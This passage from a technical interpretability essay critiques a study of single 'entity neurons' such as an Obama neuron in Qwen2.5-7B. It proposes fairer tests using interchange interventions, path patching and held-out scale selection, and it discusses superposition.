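The wrong neurons' failure matters most here. If strongly activating any early neuron made the model more likely to produce a famous name or place, the wrong neurons should have scored well too.

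Of the 79 entities, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with several. Yona and colleagues also divided the probability of the right answer under injection by its probability with the name present. Under this other criterion, an entity passed if the ratio was at least 0.30 and at least 0.05 higher than both the ratio without injection and the ratio with a wrong neuron. Of the 131 entities, 74 passed with one neuron and 75 with several.

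A ratio is easy to satisfy when the model gives the correct answer a low probability even with the name present. If the model gives "Honolulu" a probability of 60% when the prompt contains Obama's name, the probability with the injection has to reach 18%. If the model gives it only 0.1%, then 0.03% is enough, and the model would almost never produce that answer. The 79 are presumably the entities with at least one correct answer when the name was present. If so, the model got both questions wrong for the other 52 of the 131 entities even with the name present, and some of these may count as successes.

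### What the search over scales can hide

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best scale for each entity can make the results too optimistic, and they call a fixed scale an important next step. They also say their questions cover few relations, and that scores based on the first token can miss longer answers or reflect lexical priming.

The small number of questions makes the problem with the scale worse. If 109 questions cover 79 entities, with at most two each, then 49 of the entities have only one question. For those entities, the same question was used both to choose the best scale and to measure success.

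Luck alone probably can't explain the result. If each scale had a 1.8% chance of putting the right token in the top five, the rate for wrong neurons, nine independent tries would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%. But at 10% per try, they would succeed 61% of the time. So we need to know how often wrong neurons succeed when tested at all nine scales, particularly at the largest ones. If Yona and colleagues tested the wrong neuron only at the scale that suited the right one, the comparison was uneven.

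A large scale also changes what a success means. In the previous section's example, four neurons each add $5v$ at Obama's name, and later layers may need most of the total to identify him. Injecting one neuron's signal at a scale of 1 supplies only $5v$, so the model may fail to identify him. At a scale of 4, the same neuron supplies about $20v$ and can replace all four. Success at that scale would show that later layers can identify Obama from the direction $v$, but not that one neuron is enough at its normal activation.

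This could also explain why adding more neurons helped so little. If the experimenter has already amplified the first neuron enough to replace the others, adding them has no further effect. Comparing one neuron with five at a scale of 1 would be more informative.

At the top of the range, the injected signal can be much larger than the rest of the residual stream. Suppose the rest of the stream at X has length 50 and $v$ has length 1.2. The neuron's contribution has length about 6 at a scale of 1 and about 1,150 at a scale of 200, which is 23 times the length of everything else combined. Qwen2.5 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP part reads it, so these parts would receive little besides the direction of $v$.

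An access point should work poorly under those conditions, because later MLP layers would have to add the facts about Obama to the same position, and their additions would be tiny next to an injected vector of that length. If many entities needed a scale of 64 or more, that would suggest that attention heads were extracting the answer from $v$ itself, or that $v$ directly made certain words more likely. Yona and colleagues must have the chosen scale for every entity, and publishing the distribution would help to settle this.

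First-token scoring adds another uncertainty. A model about to write "United Kingdom" gets credit for "United States", because both begin with "United". This would happen mostly with questions about countries, and the low score of the average state suggests that it seldom happens by chance. Scoring the whole answer would remove this uncertainty.

The ablation filter could also have raised or lowered the success rate. Yona and colleagues injected only neurons that had already influenced recall when scaled by −3, and a vector that changes an answer in one direction will probably change it in the other. The 69 neurons that failed the filter would therefore probably have a lower success rate. However, some of them may have failed only because other neurons could replace them. Such a neuron can restore the answer by itself even though the model doesn't need it, so the filter excludes some of the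 cases that injection is best at detecting. Injecting all 200 neurons would show which effect is larger.

### Other models

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result, with the right neurons again doing better than both controls. In Qwen3-8B they also did better, but by a smaller and less consistent margin across the 42 entities tested. The neuron for Donald Trump succeeded there, unlike the one for Obama.

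Results vary widely outside the Qwen family. The table uses the ratio criterion and several neurons per entity for every model. The last column counts neurons that did not pass the ablation filter as failures, so its values are lower bounds.

| Model | Passed ablation | Passed injection | Share of those tested | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 57% | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 62% | 11.5% |
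| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 36% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Among the neurons tested, OLMo's success rate is slightly higher than Qwen's, but far fewer OLMo neurons reached this test. The gap between OLMo and Llama is too large to be explained by chance in small samples. With 37 entities, OLMo's true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 76%, and Llama's from about 5% to 26%.

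Depth may partly explain the failures. The candidates in these other models tend to be in deeper layers, and an injection at layer 15 might come too late, because the early MLP layers that add facts at the name have already run on the letter X. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo's candidates are also deeper than Qwen's. Llama and Mistral may spread an entity's identity over more neurons than Yona and colleagues injected, or the search may have picked the wrong neurons.

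### A fairer test

The main fix is to choose the scale using some relations and measure success on others. With ten relations per entity, an experimenter could find the best scale using questions about Obama's birthplace, party, profession, children and university, then test that scale on questions about his wife, his vice president and the remaining relations. A scale that happens to make "Honolulu" likely but does nothing else will fail on the second group.

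Yona and colleagues propose a fixed scale, which would remove the selection but might not suit some neurons. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found that the best strength differs considerably between neurons. They looked for small sets of neurons inside attention heads that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into French. In Llama 3.2 3B, they took the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effect on the French answer and varied the strength of single neurons and pairs from that set.

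Some of these neurons made the right answer less likely, although the estimate had predicted the opposite. The effect also wasn't proportional to the strength, and pairs of neurons worked best when each had a different strength. Ernst and colleagues had already adjusted for how much each neuron's activation normally changes on the task, so that adjustment doesn't make one scale suit every neuron. The neurons they studied are in a different part of the model from entity cells, but MLP neurons could well behave the same way.

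A separate scale for each neuron is reasonable as long as the experimenter chooses it on one set of questions and tests it on another. Ernst and colleagues split the examples for each task in half, picked the neurons and strengths on one half, and reported results on the other. Across 12 tasks and three models, 64 neurons or fewer were usually enough to make the model perform the task, so the effect can hold on examples that weren't used to choose the neurons and strengths.

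The experimenter should also report how many entities succeed within the neuron's natural range. To find that range, they can record neuron 10941's activation on a few thousand ordinary sentences about Obama. If the activation lies between 3 and 7 on nearly all of them, a success at 5 supports a claim about how the model normally works, but one that first appears at 300 only supports a claim about what the output vector can be made to do.

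Wrong neurons need to be tested the same way as the right one, including trying all nine scales and choosing the best. Matching them to the right neuron on the length of their contribution would also help, as in the ablation test. Testing several wrong neurons per entity would show how often the full search succeeds by chance.

Finally, the error bars should treat the entity as the unit, since two questions about Obama depend on the same neuron and the same chosen scale. The margin of error on the published 63.3% would be about 9 percentage points if the 109 questions were independent, and about 11 if both questions about an entity always succeeded or failed together. The difference could be much larger in a test with many questions per entity. With 100 questions about each of 20 entities, the 2,000 answers could carry little more information than 20 independent ones.

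### Replacing one entity's signal with another's

An interchange intervention avoids the choice of scale. The experimenter runs the model on one text, records the value of a neuron or some other part, and puts that value into a run on a different text. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, write it as

$$\text{II}(M, F, x, x') = \tau\big(M_{F \leftarrow F(x')}(x)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $F$ is the part under test, and $F(x')$ is the value of $F$ on the source text $x'$. The model processes the base text $x$ with $F$ fixed at that value, and $\tau$ picks out the token the model predicts.

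To apply this to Obama, the experimenter could use "Barack Obama gave a speech" as the source and "Donald Trump is married to" as the base. They would record neuron 10941's activation at the end of Obama's name, then set the neuron to that value at the end of Trump's. If the neuron determines whom the text is about, the model's answer should change from "Melania" to "Michelle".

This is stricter than injection at a placeholder because the value comes from a real text, so the experimenter can't keep increasing it until the output changes. Huang and colleagues point out that most possible interventions set a model's internal values to something that no input would produce. The prediction is also more demanding, because the injected signal has to displace a real entity rather than fill a gap.

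This test may be too strict if the experimenter changes only one neuron. Trump's top neuron, number 11948 in layer 1, would still be active. The later layers would then receive signals for both men, and the model could still output "Melania" even if neuron 10941 normally identifies Obama. A fairer test would set both neurons to the values they have in the text about Obama.

The experimenter also needs to know how large an effect is possible. They can first exchange the whole residual stream at the end of the name, then the whole MLP layer, then only the two neurons. Suppose these exchanges change the answer to "Michelle" in 90%, 60% and 45% of cases. The two neurons then produce most of the effect of exchanging the whole MLP layer. If exchanging the whole residual stream changes only 5% of answers, the chosen position is probably wrong, and a failure to change the answer with the neurons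 is little evidence that the model doesn't use them.

### Measuring what changes and what stays

An exchange that turns "Melania" into "Michelle" could succeed by changing the answer to every question in the text. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the intended change and the side effects. It covers 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, as well as verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

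Their cause score is the share of cases in which exchanging a feature changes the target attribute to its value for the source entity. For example, putting the continent feature from a text about Tokyo into a text about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia. The isolation score is the share of cases in which the other attributes stay the same, so the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of the two.

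These scores are designed for features that carry one attribute each. An access point should behave differently, because if a neuron identifies the city, exchanging its value should change the continent, the language and the city's other attributes together. The table shows what three idealised neurons would score when the target attribute is the continent.

| Neuron | Cause | Isolation | Average |
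|---|---|---|---|
| Carries only the continent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifies the city | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Has no effect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A study of entity neurons has to report the two scores separately, because their average can't distinguish a perfect access point from a neuron that does nothing. It should also redefine isolation to measure whether answers about other entities stay the same, rather than whether other attributes of the same entity do.

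A text that mentions two people makes this easy to test. After "Donald Trump met Angela Merkel", the experimenter replaces the neurons' activations at Trump's name with those for Obama, then asks about both people in the text. Answers about Trump should become answers about Obama, and answers about Merkel shouldn't change. The cause score would be the share of questions about Trump that now get Obama's answer, averaged over many relations. The isolation score would be the share of questions about Merkel that keep their original answer.

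The choice of relations matters because some attributes reveal others. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country determines its continent, and that the time zone is a good clue to the country, while latitude and longitude are nearly unrelated. For people, a neuron that carried only nationality could change the answers about country, language and capital city, which would look like three successes. Spouse, birth year and university would be better tests. The experimenter should also leave out questions for which both entities have the same answer, such as the country of Trump and Obama.

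Huang and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly before any intervention. They then test each method on prompt templates not used to fit it, and separately on new entities. The first split can be applied directly to the Obama neuron. The second can test the search procedure. An experimenter could settle the scoring rule and the range of scales on 100 entities, then measure how often the same procedure works on another 100.

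With Llama2-7B, the methods that did best on the benchmark located directions spread across many activations rather than individual neurons. That result is about separating an entity's attributes from one another, so a single neuron could still identify the entity as a whole. An experimenter whose neuron fails may want to exchange a direction instead, but using directions has a separate problem.

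### When exchanging a direction misleads

A direction can produce the predicted change even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. To exchange a direction, the experimenter measures how far the activations extend along it in each run and changes only that amount. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the activations in the source and base runs, the result is

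$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{v}$$

A layer with two units is enough to show the problem. Unit 1 tracks the entity, with an activation of 1 for Obama and −1 for Trump, but its output weight is 0, so it doesn't affect anything later in the model. Unit 2 has an output weight of 1, but its activation is always 0. The layer's output is therefore 0 for both men.

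Now the experimenter exchanges the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking its value from the Obama run $(1,0)$ and putting it into the Trump run $(-1,0)$. The two runs differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the formula gives

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 because the exchange along the diagonal turns a difference in unit 1, which has no influence on the output, into a change in unit 2, which does. Since unit 2 never distinguished the two men, the rise doesn't show that the diagonal carries the entity's identity to later layers.

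Exchanging the whole layer exposes the mistake, because it replaces $(-1,0)$ with $(1,0)$ and the output stays at 0. If exchanging a direction has a large effect but exchanging the whole layer has none, the experimenter should suspect this illusion. This pattern isn't proof, because it could also arise if other parts of the layer meaningfully oppose the direction.

Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers, because many directions in their activations don't affect the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, an MLP layer converts 18,944 activations into a vector of 3,584 numbers. At least 15,360 independent directions therefore have no effect on the output, and activations along some of them probably differ between texts about Obama and texts about Trump.

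They also found the illusion in a real model. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They searched an MLP layer for the most effective direction and found one that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had indicated that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction carrying the same information in the residual stream, and there further experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

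Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on how we divide up the layer. In the example with two units, we could describe the activation $(1,0)$ as half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$. The first half adds 0.5 to the output and the second subtracts 0.5. On this description, both diagonals carry the entity and their effects normally cancel, but the exchange stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find the one with cancelling diagonals implausible for real models because it would require such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two parts that communicate a feature.

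A direction can also be genuine even if part of it has no influence on the output. Suppose both units are at 1 for Obama and at −1 for Trump, and the output weights are 2 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. Exchanging the diagonal now replaces $(-1,-1)$ with $(1,1)$, and the output changes from −2 to 2, exactly as it would if the text had been about Obama. Unit 2 contributes nothing, but unit 1 both tracks the entity and affects the output. A test that rejected every direction with an uninfluential part would wrongly reject this one. The experimenter should instead check whether the influential part differs between the two runs when neither is modified.

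### Why a natural value protects a single neuron

Swapping a single neuron's activation between two runs can't produce this illusion. The swap changes the residual stream by the difference in the neuron's activation multiplied by its output vector. That change is zero if the neuron doesn't distinguish Obama from Trump, and it has no effect if later layers don't use the output vector. In the two-unit example, swapping either unit alone correctly leaves the output at 0.

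The protection disappears when the experimenter multiplies the value. A neuron might average 0.20 over entities and rise to 0.25 for Obama, so its natural contribution barely distinguishes him from anyone else. At a scale of 200, injection sets it to 10.2, a value it may never reach on any text. The neuron then acts like unit 2, whose output vector could affect the answer but normally does so only when the experimenter turns the unit on.

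Yona and colleagues' search could select such a neuron because it ranks neurons by standardised readings. If this neuron's activation on the generic prompts averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.0025, an activation of 0.25 gives a reading of 20. A neuron whose activation rises from an average of 0 to 20, with a standard deviation of 1, gets the same reading.

The ablation filter gives some protection against this. Scaling the neuron by −3 would change its activation from 0.25 to −0.75, a small change that would be unlikely to affect recall unless its output vector were unusually long. Most of the neurons that passed the filter therefore probably contribute noticeably at their normal values. But an injection at a scale of 200 can push a neuron much further from its usual value than the filter did.

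Setting one neuron to a natural value can still create an unnatural combination of activations. The value 5 may be normal for neuron 10941 when a text names Obama, but many other neurons also respond to him in such texts. In Yona and colleagues' test, every other neuron in the layer has its average value, and no real entity may produce that pattern. An experimenter can estimate how unusual the result is by comparing the residual stream at X, a few layers later, with the residual stream at each of a few thousand real names. If it is much further from its nearest neighbours than real names are from theirs, the experimenter should repeat the test as an exchange between two named people, where more of the surrounding activity comes from ordinary text.

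## Tracing which later computations read the neuron

Ablation and injection both measure the model's answer, so neither shows how neuron 10941 produces its effect. Suppose removing the neuron makes the model fail to say whom Barack Obama married. The model might use the neuron to retrieve facts about Obama. The neuron might only signal that the name is familiar, which makes attention heads attend more to the name. It might make related words such as "Michelle" more likely whatever the question is. Or it might strengthen or weaken signals from other parts of the model.

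These roles predict different changes between the neuron and the answer. To test these predictions, an experimenter has to find the neuron's readers, the later components whose output depends on what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Every later component at that position receives the neuron's output, but the component's weights determine whether it responds. A neuron in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B could have readers in any of the 25 later layers.

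### What the route of factual recall predicts

Geva and colleagues (2023) traced a route in which MLP layers add facts at the name before attention heads extract the matching one. If neuron 10941 is an access point on this route, removing it should first change the activations of MLP neurons a few layers later, still at Obama's name. By the middle layers, the vector at his name should contain less information about Hawaii, Michelle and the Democratic Party. The heads should then copy less of this information to the final position, and the answer should get worse. If the answer gets worse while the vector at the name keeps its facts, the neuron must work in some other way.

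In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers at the end of the athlete's name, but couldn't find an understandable algorithm there, because many neurons contributed and each also responded to other things. They suggested that there may be no such algorithm. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network that memorises such pairs may have no meaningful steps in between.

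An access point would be a meaningful step of this kind because it would divide the lookup into two parts. The first would map several names to a single person, and the second would map that person to the facts. The first part would be interpretable even if the second were not.

Factual recall in Qwen-based models seems to depend more on attention than on MLP layers, so attention heads might read neuron 10941 directly, with little processing by MLP layers in between. An experimenter should measure both paths in Qwen instead of assuming that the one found in GPT-2 dominates.

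### Changing one path at a time

Hu and colleagues recommend perturbing particular paths once an experimenter has assigned roles to several components. Path patching does this by changing what one chosen reader receives from the neuron. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the name just before the reader, $v$ the neuron's output vector, $a$ its normal activation and $a'$ the replacement. The experimenter gives the reader

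$$x' = x + (a' - a)\,v$$

while every other component still receives the normal stream. If the neuron's activation is 5 for Obama and 0.2 on average, this subtracts $4.8v$ from the input of a single reader. The reader's output changes, and the rest of the model runs on from there. If the answer gets worse, the reader uses the neuron's signal.

An attention head uses the vector at the name in two ways, and each needs its own test. The head calculates a key, which affects how much attention the name gets, and a value, which is the information the head copies. If the neuron only signals familiarity, changing the key should reduce recall and changing the value should have little effect. If the heads copy information about Obama from the neuron, changing the value should affect recall.

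A neuron's effect often reaches the answer by more than one path. Suppose neuron 10941 can affect the answer to "Barack Obama is married to" in only two ways. On the mediated path, later MLP layers read the neuron at Obama's name and add facts about him, which an attention head copies to the final position. On the direct path, the head reads the neuron's output directly. The table shows invented logits for "Michelle" under the four possible combinations.

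| Neuron's output as the head receives it | Later MLP outputs at the name | Logit of "Michelle" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 12 |
| Removed | Normal | 10 |
| Normal | As they are without the neuron | 8 |
| Removed | As they are without the neuron | 7 |

To get these numbers, the experimenter runs the model normally and then with the neuron set to zero, saving the outputs of the later MLPs at the name each time. These two runs give the first and last rows. For the second row, the experimenter sets the neuron to zero but holds those MLP outputs at their normal values. For the third, they leave the neuron unchanged and insert the MLP outputs from the zeroed run.

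The total effect of the neuron is $12 - 7 = 5$. Blocking the mediated path and then the direct one splits the total like this:

$$\underbrace{(12 - 8)}_{\text{mediated}} + \underbrace{(8 - 7)}_{\text{direct}} = 4 + 1 = 5$$

Blocking the direct path first gives a different split:

$$\underbrace{(12 - 10)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(10 - 7)}_{\text{mediated}} = 2 + 3 = 5$$

The two splits differ because the paths interact. For example, the neuron's output might make the head attend more to Obama's name, which helps more when the MLP layers have added facts for the head to copy. The experimenter should report both results, which put the mediated share between 60% and 80%. A share that high is consistent with the neuron being an access point. If most of the effect were direct, the output vector itself would probably be making "Michelle" more likely, either by priming the word or because the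 neuron's weights hold the fact.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to match neurons with the heads that read them. They studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". They changed a neuron at the subject and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while holding fixed the value that one head reads from that position. If part of the effect disappeared, they attributed that part to the head.

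In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled the choice of verb early in training, but a different head controlled it later. Accuracy stayed high, at 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. Some of the same neurons remained important throughout, so a neuron can keep its effect on the answer even when a different head starts reading it. An experimenter who traces the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B should therefore repeat the tracing in the instruction-tuned version, even though the search picks the same neuron in both.

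Yao and colleagues also measure how much of the answer a single component controls. In the Obama case, let $G$ be the log-probability of "Melania" minus that of "Michelle". The experimenter measures $G$ on a question about Trump, on the same question about Obama, and on the Trump question with one head's output taken from the Obama run. The head's sufficiency is

$$\frac{G_{\text{Trump}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{Trump}} - G_{\text{Obama}}}$$

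If these values are 6 for Trump, −6 for Obama and 3 after the swap, the head has a sufficiency of $3/12$, or 25%.

By the end of training, 18 neurons and one head made up the main channel for verb agreement in Pythia-1B, and the information passed through a single dimension of the head. One dimension is enough to distinguish singular from plural, but distinguishing thousands of people will require many more, and probably more heads. Several later components may therefore read a neuron for Obama, each responsible for a small part of its effect.

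### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Answering some questions takes an intermediate step that an experimenter can look for inside the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The expected steps are Dallas to Texas, then Texas to Austin.

Arora and colleagues used a gradient method called RelP to find the neurons involved. RelP treats the model as approximately linear around one input by holding some quantities fixed, including the attention weights. It then multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. They started from the five most probable next tokens and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of those tokens' total score.

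For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. A language model had already written descriptions of what activates each neuron, and Arora and colleagues used these to pick 23 by hand and sort them into six groups. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | Layers, out of 0 to 31 | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
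| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group of neurons, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. We would expect this if those neurons supply the state while others determine that the answer should be a capital. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports a matching result for groups of learned features, where suppressing the "capital" step made a model answer "Texas".

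Arora and colleagues then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. These multipliers are much more modest than −3 or 200, since they never reverse the neuron's contribution and at most double it.

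This neuron affects what kind of place the model names, whichever state the question is about. By contrast, swapping the signal of an access point for Obama should change whose wife the model names, but the answer should still be someone's wife.

The evidence is weaker for the six groups than for neuron 8079. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues tried six steering multipliers and chose which effects to show, which raises the same problem as choosing the best injection scale. Steering random groups of the same size, drawn from the other 234 neurons, would show how often the top answer changes by chance. The lack of an effect for the "state" group is also hard to interpret, because other neurons could have replaced its contribution.

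Steering a group of neurons doesn't show which later neurons read it. To test whether the Texas neurons act through the Austin neurons, an experimenter could suppress the Texas group and check whether the Austin neurons become less active. With the Texas group still suppressed, they could then hold the Austin neurons at their normal values. If "Austin" becomes the top answer again, the Austin neurons probably carry most of the Texas group's effect. But the Austin neurons are so close to the output that they might restore the answer no matter what had disrupted it, so the experimenter also needs to see their activity drop when the Texas group is suppressed.

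Arora and colleagues estimate the strength of such connections with RelP. They calculate what fraction of a reader's activation comes from the source neuron, then multiply it by the reader's contribution to the output. If a reader's activation is 10, the source supplies 4 of it, and the reader contributes 3 to the output, the connection's strength is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. On a test of verb agreement, direct effects were better at identifying the connections the model needed than total effects, which include paths through other MLP layers.

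An experimenter could use the same method to shortlist later computations that read the Obama neuron. But RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing how much attention a name gets. A familiarity neuron could be important and still get a low score, so the experimenter should also patch the keys directly.

Steering the two "Dallas" neurons together changed the answer to a question about Dallas, though neither neuron appears to be specific to the city. According to their automatic descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Answering the question may only require the information that Dallas is in Texas. A question about the mayor of Dallas would test whether these neurons also help the model distinguish Dallas from Houston.

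### Neurons that affect every fact

Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Balogh's attribution search in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small repeatedly turned up similarly widespread neurons. He interprets them as routing neurons, which strengthen or suppress signals already in the residual stream and do not store the facts.

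After he set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 8 percentage points. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by between 0.3 and 24.3 points, hardly changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. A possible explanation is that several of the recurring neurons have output vectors that push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and", so removing them leaves more probability for "Paris" or "Jupiter".

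Balogh also ran a small interchange test on five pairs of countries. He copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about the other's. The probability the model gave to the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points in every pair. He treats this only as an illustration because there were so few pairs.

A test with 160 factual prompts gives better evidence that this layer does not retrieve most facts. Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside his routing group and checked which words the total made most likely. The correct word was in the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. The layer did best when the context left few plausible next words, as with "second" after "300,000 km per".

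The evidence that the neurons route signals is weaker than the evidence that they do not store these facts. Balogh's best evidence for routing is that the layer helps in some contexts and interferes in others. He identified seven neurons that are active on most ordinary text. The layer raised the probability of the correct next word by 18.7 points on average when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were. This fits a layer that corrects uncertain predictions, but it doesn't show that the seven neurons control the correction.

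One of Balogh's neurons reliably indicates when the correcting group is active, yet setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares it to a vote counter, since removing the counter does not change the result of the election. He describes the routing scheme as a summary of activation patterns and does not claim that each neuron causes the step it marks.

Balogh is the study's only author, and he covers only one layer of a small model in detail. That layer is the last MLP layer, so its neurons, unlike neuron 10941, have no later attention heads or MLP layers to read them. After it, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into word probabilities. Balogh looked for the same structure in the other 11 layers and did not find it. He accepts that MLP layers in the middle of the model can promote correct facts, as Geva and colleagues found, and he argues that the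 last layer mainly corrects a nearly finished prediction.

His result therefore gives little reason to think that early entity neurons are routing neurons. An experimenter can still test whether neuron 10941 is one by path patching on questions about a hundred other people and checking whether the same later computations respond the same way.

### Predictions for the Obama neuron

Before tracing the neuron, an experimenter should write down the results they expect for each role it might play. The table gives these predictions for ideal cases. "Ann" is the name of Obama's mother. The last two rows use the neuron's natural value for Obama.

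| Test | Access point | Familiarity signal | Lexical priming | Routing neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neuron and check what later MLP layers add at Obama's name | They add fewer facts about him | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless it controls those layers |
| Remove it but hold those MLP outputs at normal | Recall mostly returns | Recall stays low | Recall stays low | Depends on which signal it controls |
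| Remove it but hold the attention weights at normal | Recall stays low | Recall mostly returns | Recall stays low | Depends on which signal it controls |
| Inject it at X in "X's mother is called" | "Ann" gains most | No particular name gains | "Michelle" gains most | Names that are already likely gain or lose |
| Insert it in questions about Trump | Answers move towards Obama's | Trump's answers stay the same or get stronger | Words linked to Obama gain, whatever the question | Correct answers about Trump gain or lose together |

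For the first row, the experimenter should measure only what the later layers add. If $v$ itself points towards "Michelle", removing the neuron will make that word less prominent in the vector at the name even if no later layer has read the neuron. The experimenter should therefore subtract the neuron's own contribution from that vector before converting it into vocabulary tokens with Geva and colleagues' method.

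Comparing the question about Obama's mother with the one about his wife separates an access point from priming because both answers are women's first names. A priming neuron raises the score of the word that most often occurs near "Obama", probably "Michelle". An access point has to combine with the relation, so its signal should favour "Ann" after "mother" and "Michelle" after "married to". The model must be able to answer both questions when the name is present. The experimenter can add pairs such as birthplace and place of work, where the more famous answer is wrong for one question.

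Routing is the hardest role to test because almost any result fits it unless the experimenter specifies which signal the neuron controls. "The neuron reduces the probability of common words at the final position" is a testable claim. If it is true, removing the neuron will make words such as "the" more likely after many different names, by about the same amount. A neuron that affects only answers about Obama would not fit this claim, even if it also changes how strongly an attention head attends.

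Neuron 10941 could also have different roles for different facts. It might help later MLP layers recover Obama's party and university, but make "Michelle" more likely directly. Averaging over all questions would then suggest a mixture of direct and mediated effects that isn't true of any single fact. The experimenter should calculate the split between direct and mediated effects separately for each relation, and do the same for random neurons with contributions of similar length.

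## Deciding between one neuron, a set of neurons and a direction

Yona and colleagues' search ranks neurons one at a time, so it could only ever have returned a single neuron for Barack Obama. The model might instead identify him by a combination of neurons, with number 10941 merely the most noticeable member. A combination gives each neuron's activation $a_i$ a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

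$$s = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

If many weights can differ from zero, they define a direction in the layer's activations. If only five do, they define a set of five neurons, and if only one does, it defines a single neuron. So the claim that one neuron represents Obama is a hypothesis that all the other weights are zero or don't matter.

### More entities than neurons

Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the search found almost all the top neurons, contain 6 × 18,944 = 113,664 neurons. Wikidata, the database behind PopQA, has more than 100 million entries, or about 880 for each of these neurons. The model can't know most of them, since many are individual scientific papers, but even if it knows only 1%, there are almost nine entities per neuron. Each known entity could have its own neuron only if the model knew no more than about 0.1% of Wikidata and used these neurons for nothing else.

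*The Knowledge Microscope* makes a similar argument about Gemma 2 2B, comparing its roughly 240,000 MLP neurons with the 2 trillion tokens in its training data. It is better to compare the number of neurons with the number of entities, because most tokens don't add a new fact.

The count shows that most entities can't have a neuron to themselves, but 200 famous ones still could. The published list is little evidence that they do. Its 200 entities have 197 different top neurons, but we would expect almost the same result if each neuron served hundreds of entities. The 200 entities form 19,900 pairs. If each entity's top neuron were chosen at random from the 113,664, the expected number of pairs with the same neuron would be 19,900/113,664, or about 0.2.

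A larger search could show whether entities share neurons at random or have private ones. With 2,000 entities, and so almost 2 million pairs, random sharing should produce about 18 matches, while private neurons should produce none except for pairs like Troy and Helen of Troy, whose names share a word.

### How neurons can share entities

Superposition lets a layer represent more entities than it has neurons, by giving each entity a different combination of them. Here is an example with four neurons and six entities:

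| Entity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Donald Trump | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Angela Merkel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FBI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A later neuron can detect Obama by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1 from the sum and turning negative results into zero. This gives 1 for Obama and 0 for everything else. A similar neuron can detect each of the other five entities, even though each of the four original neurons responds to three entities.

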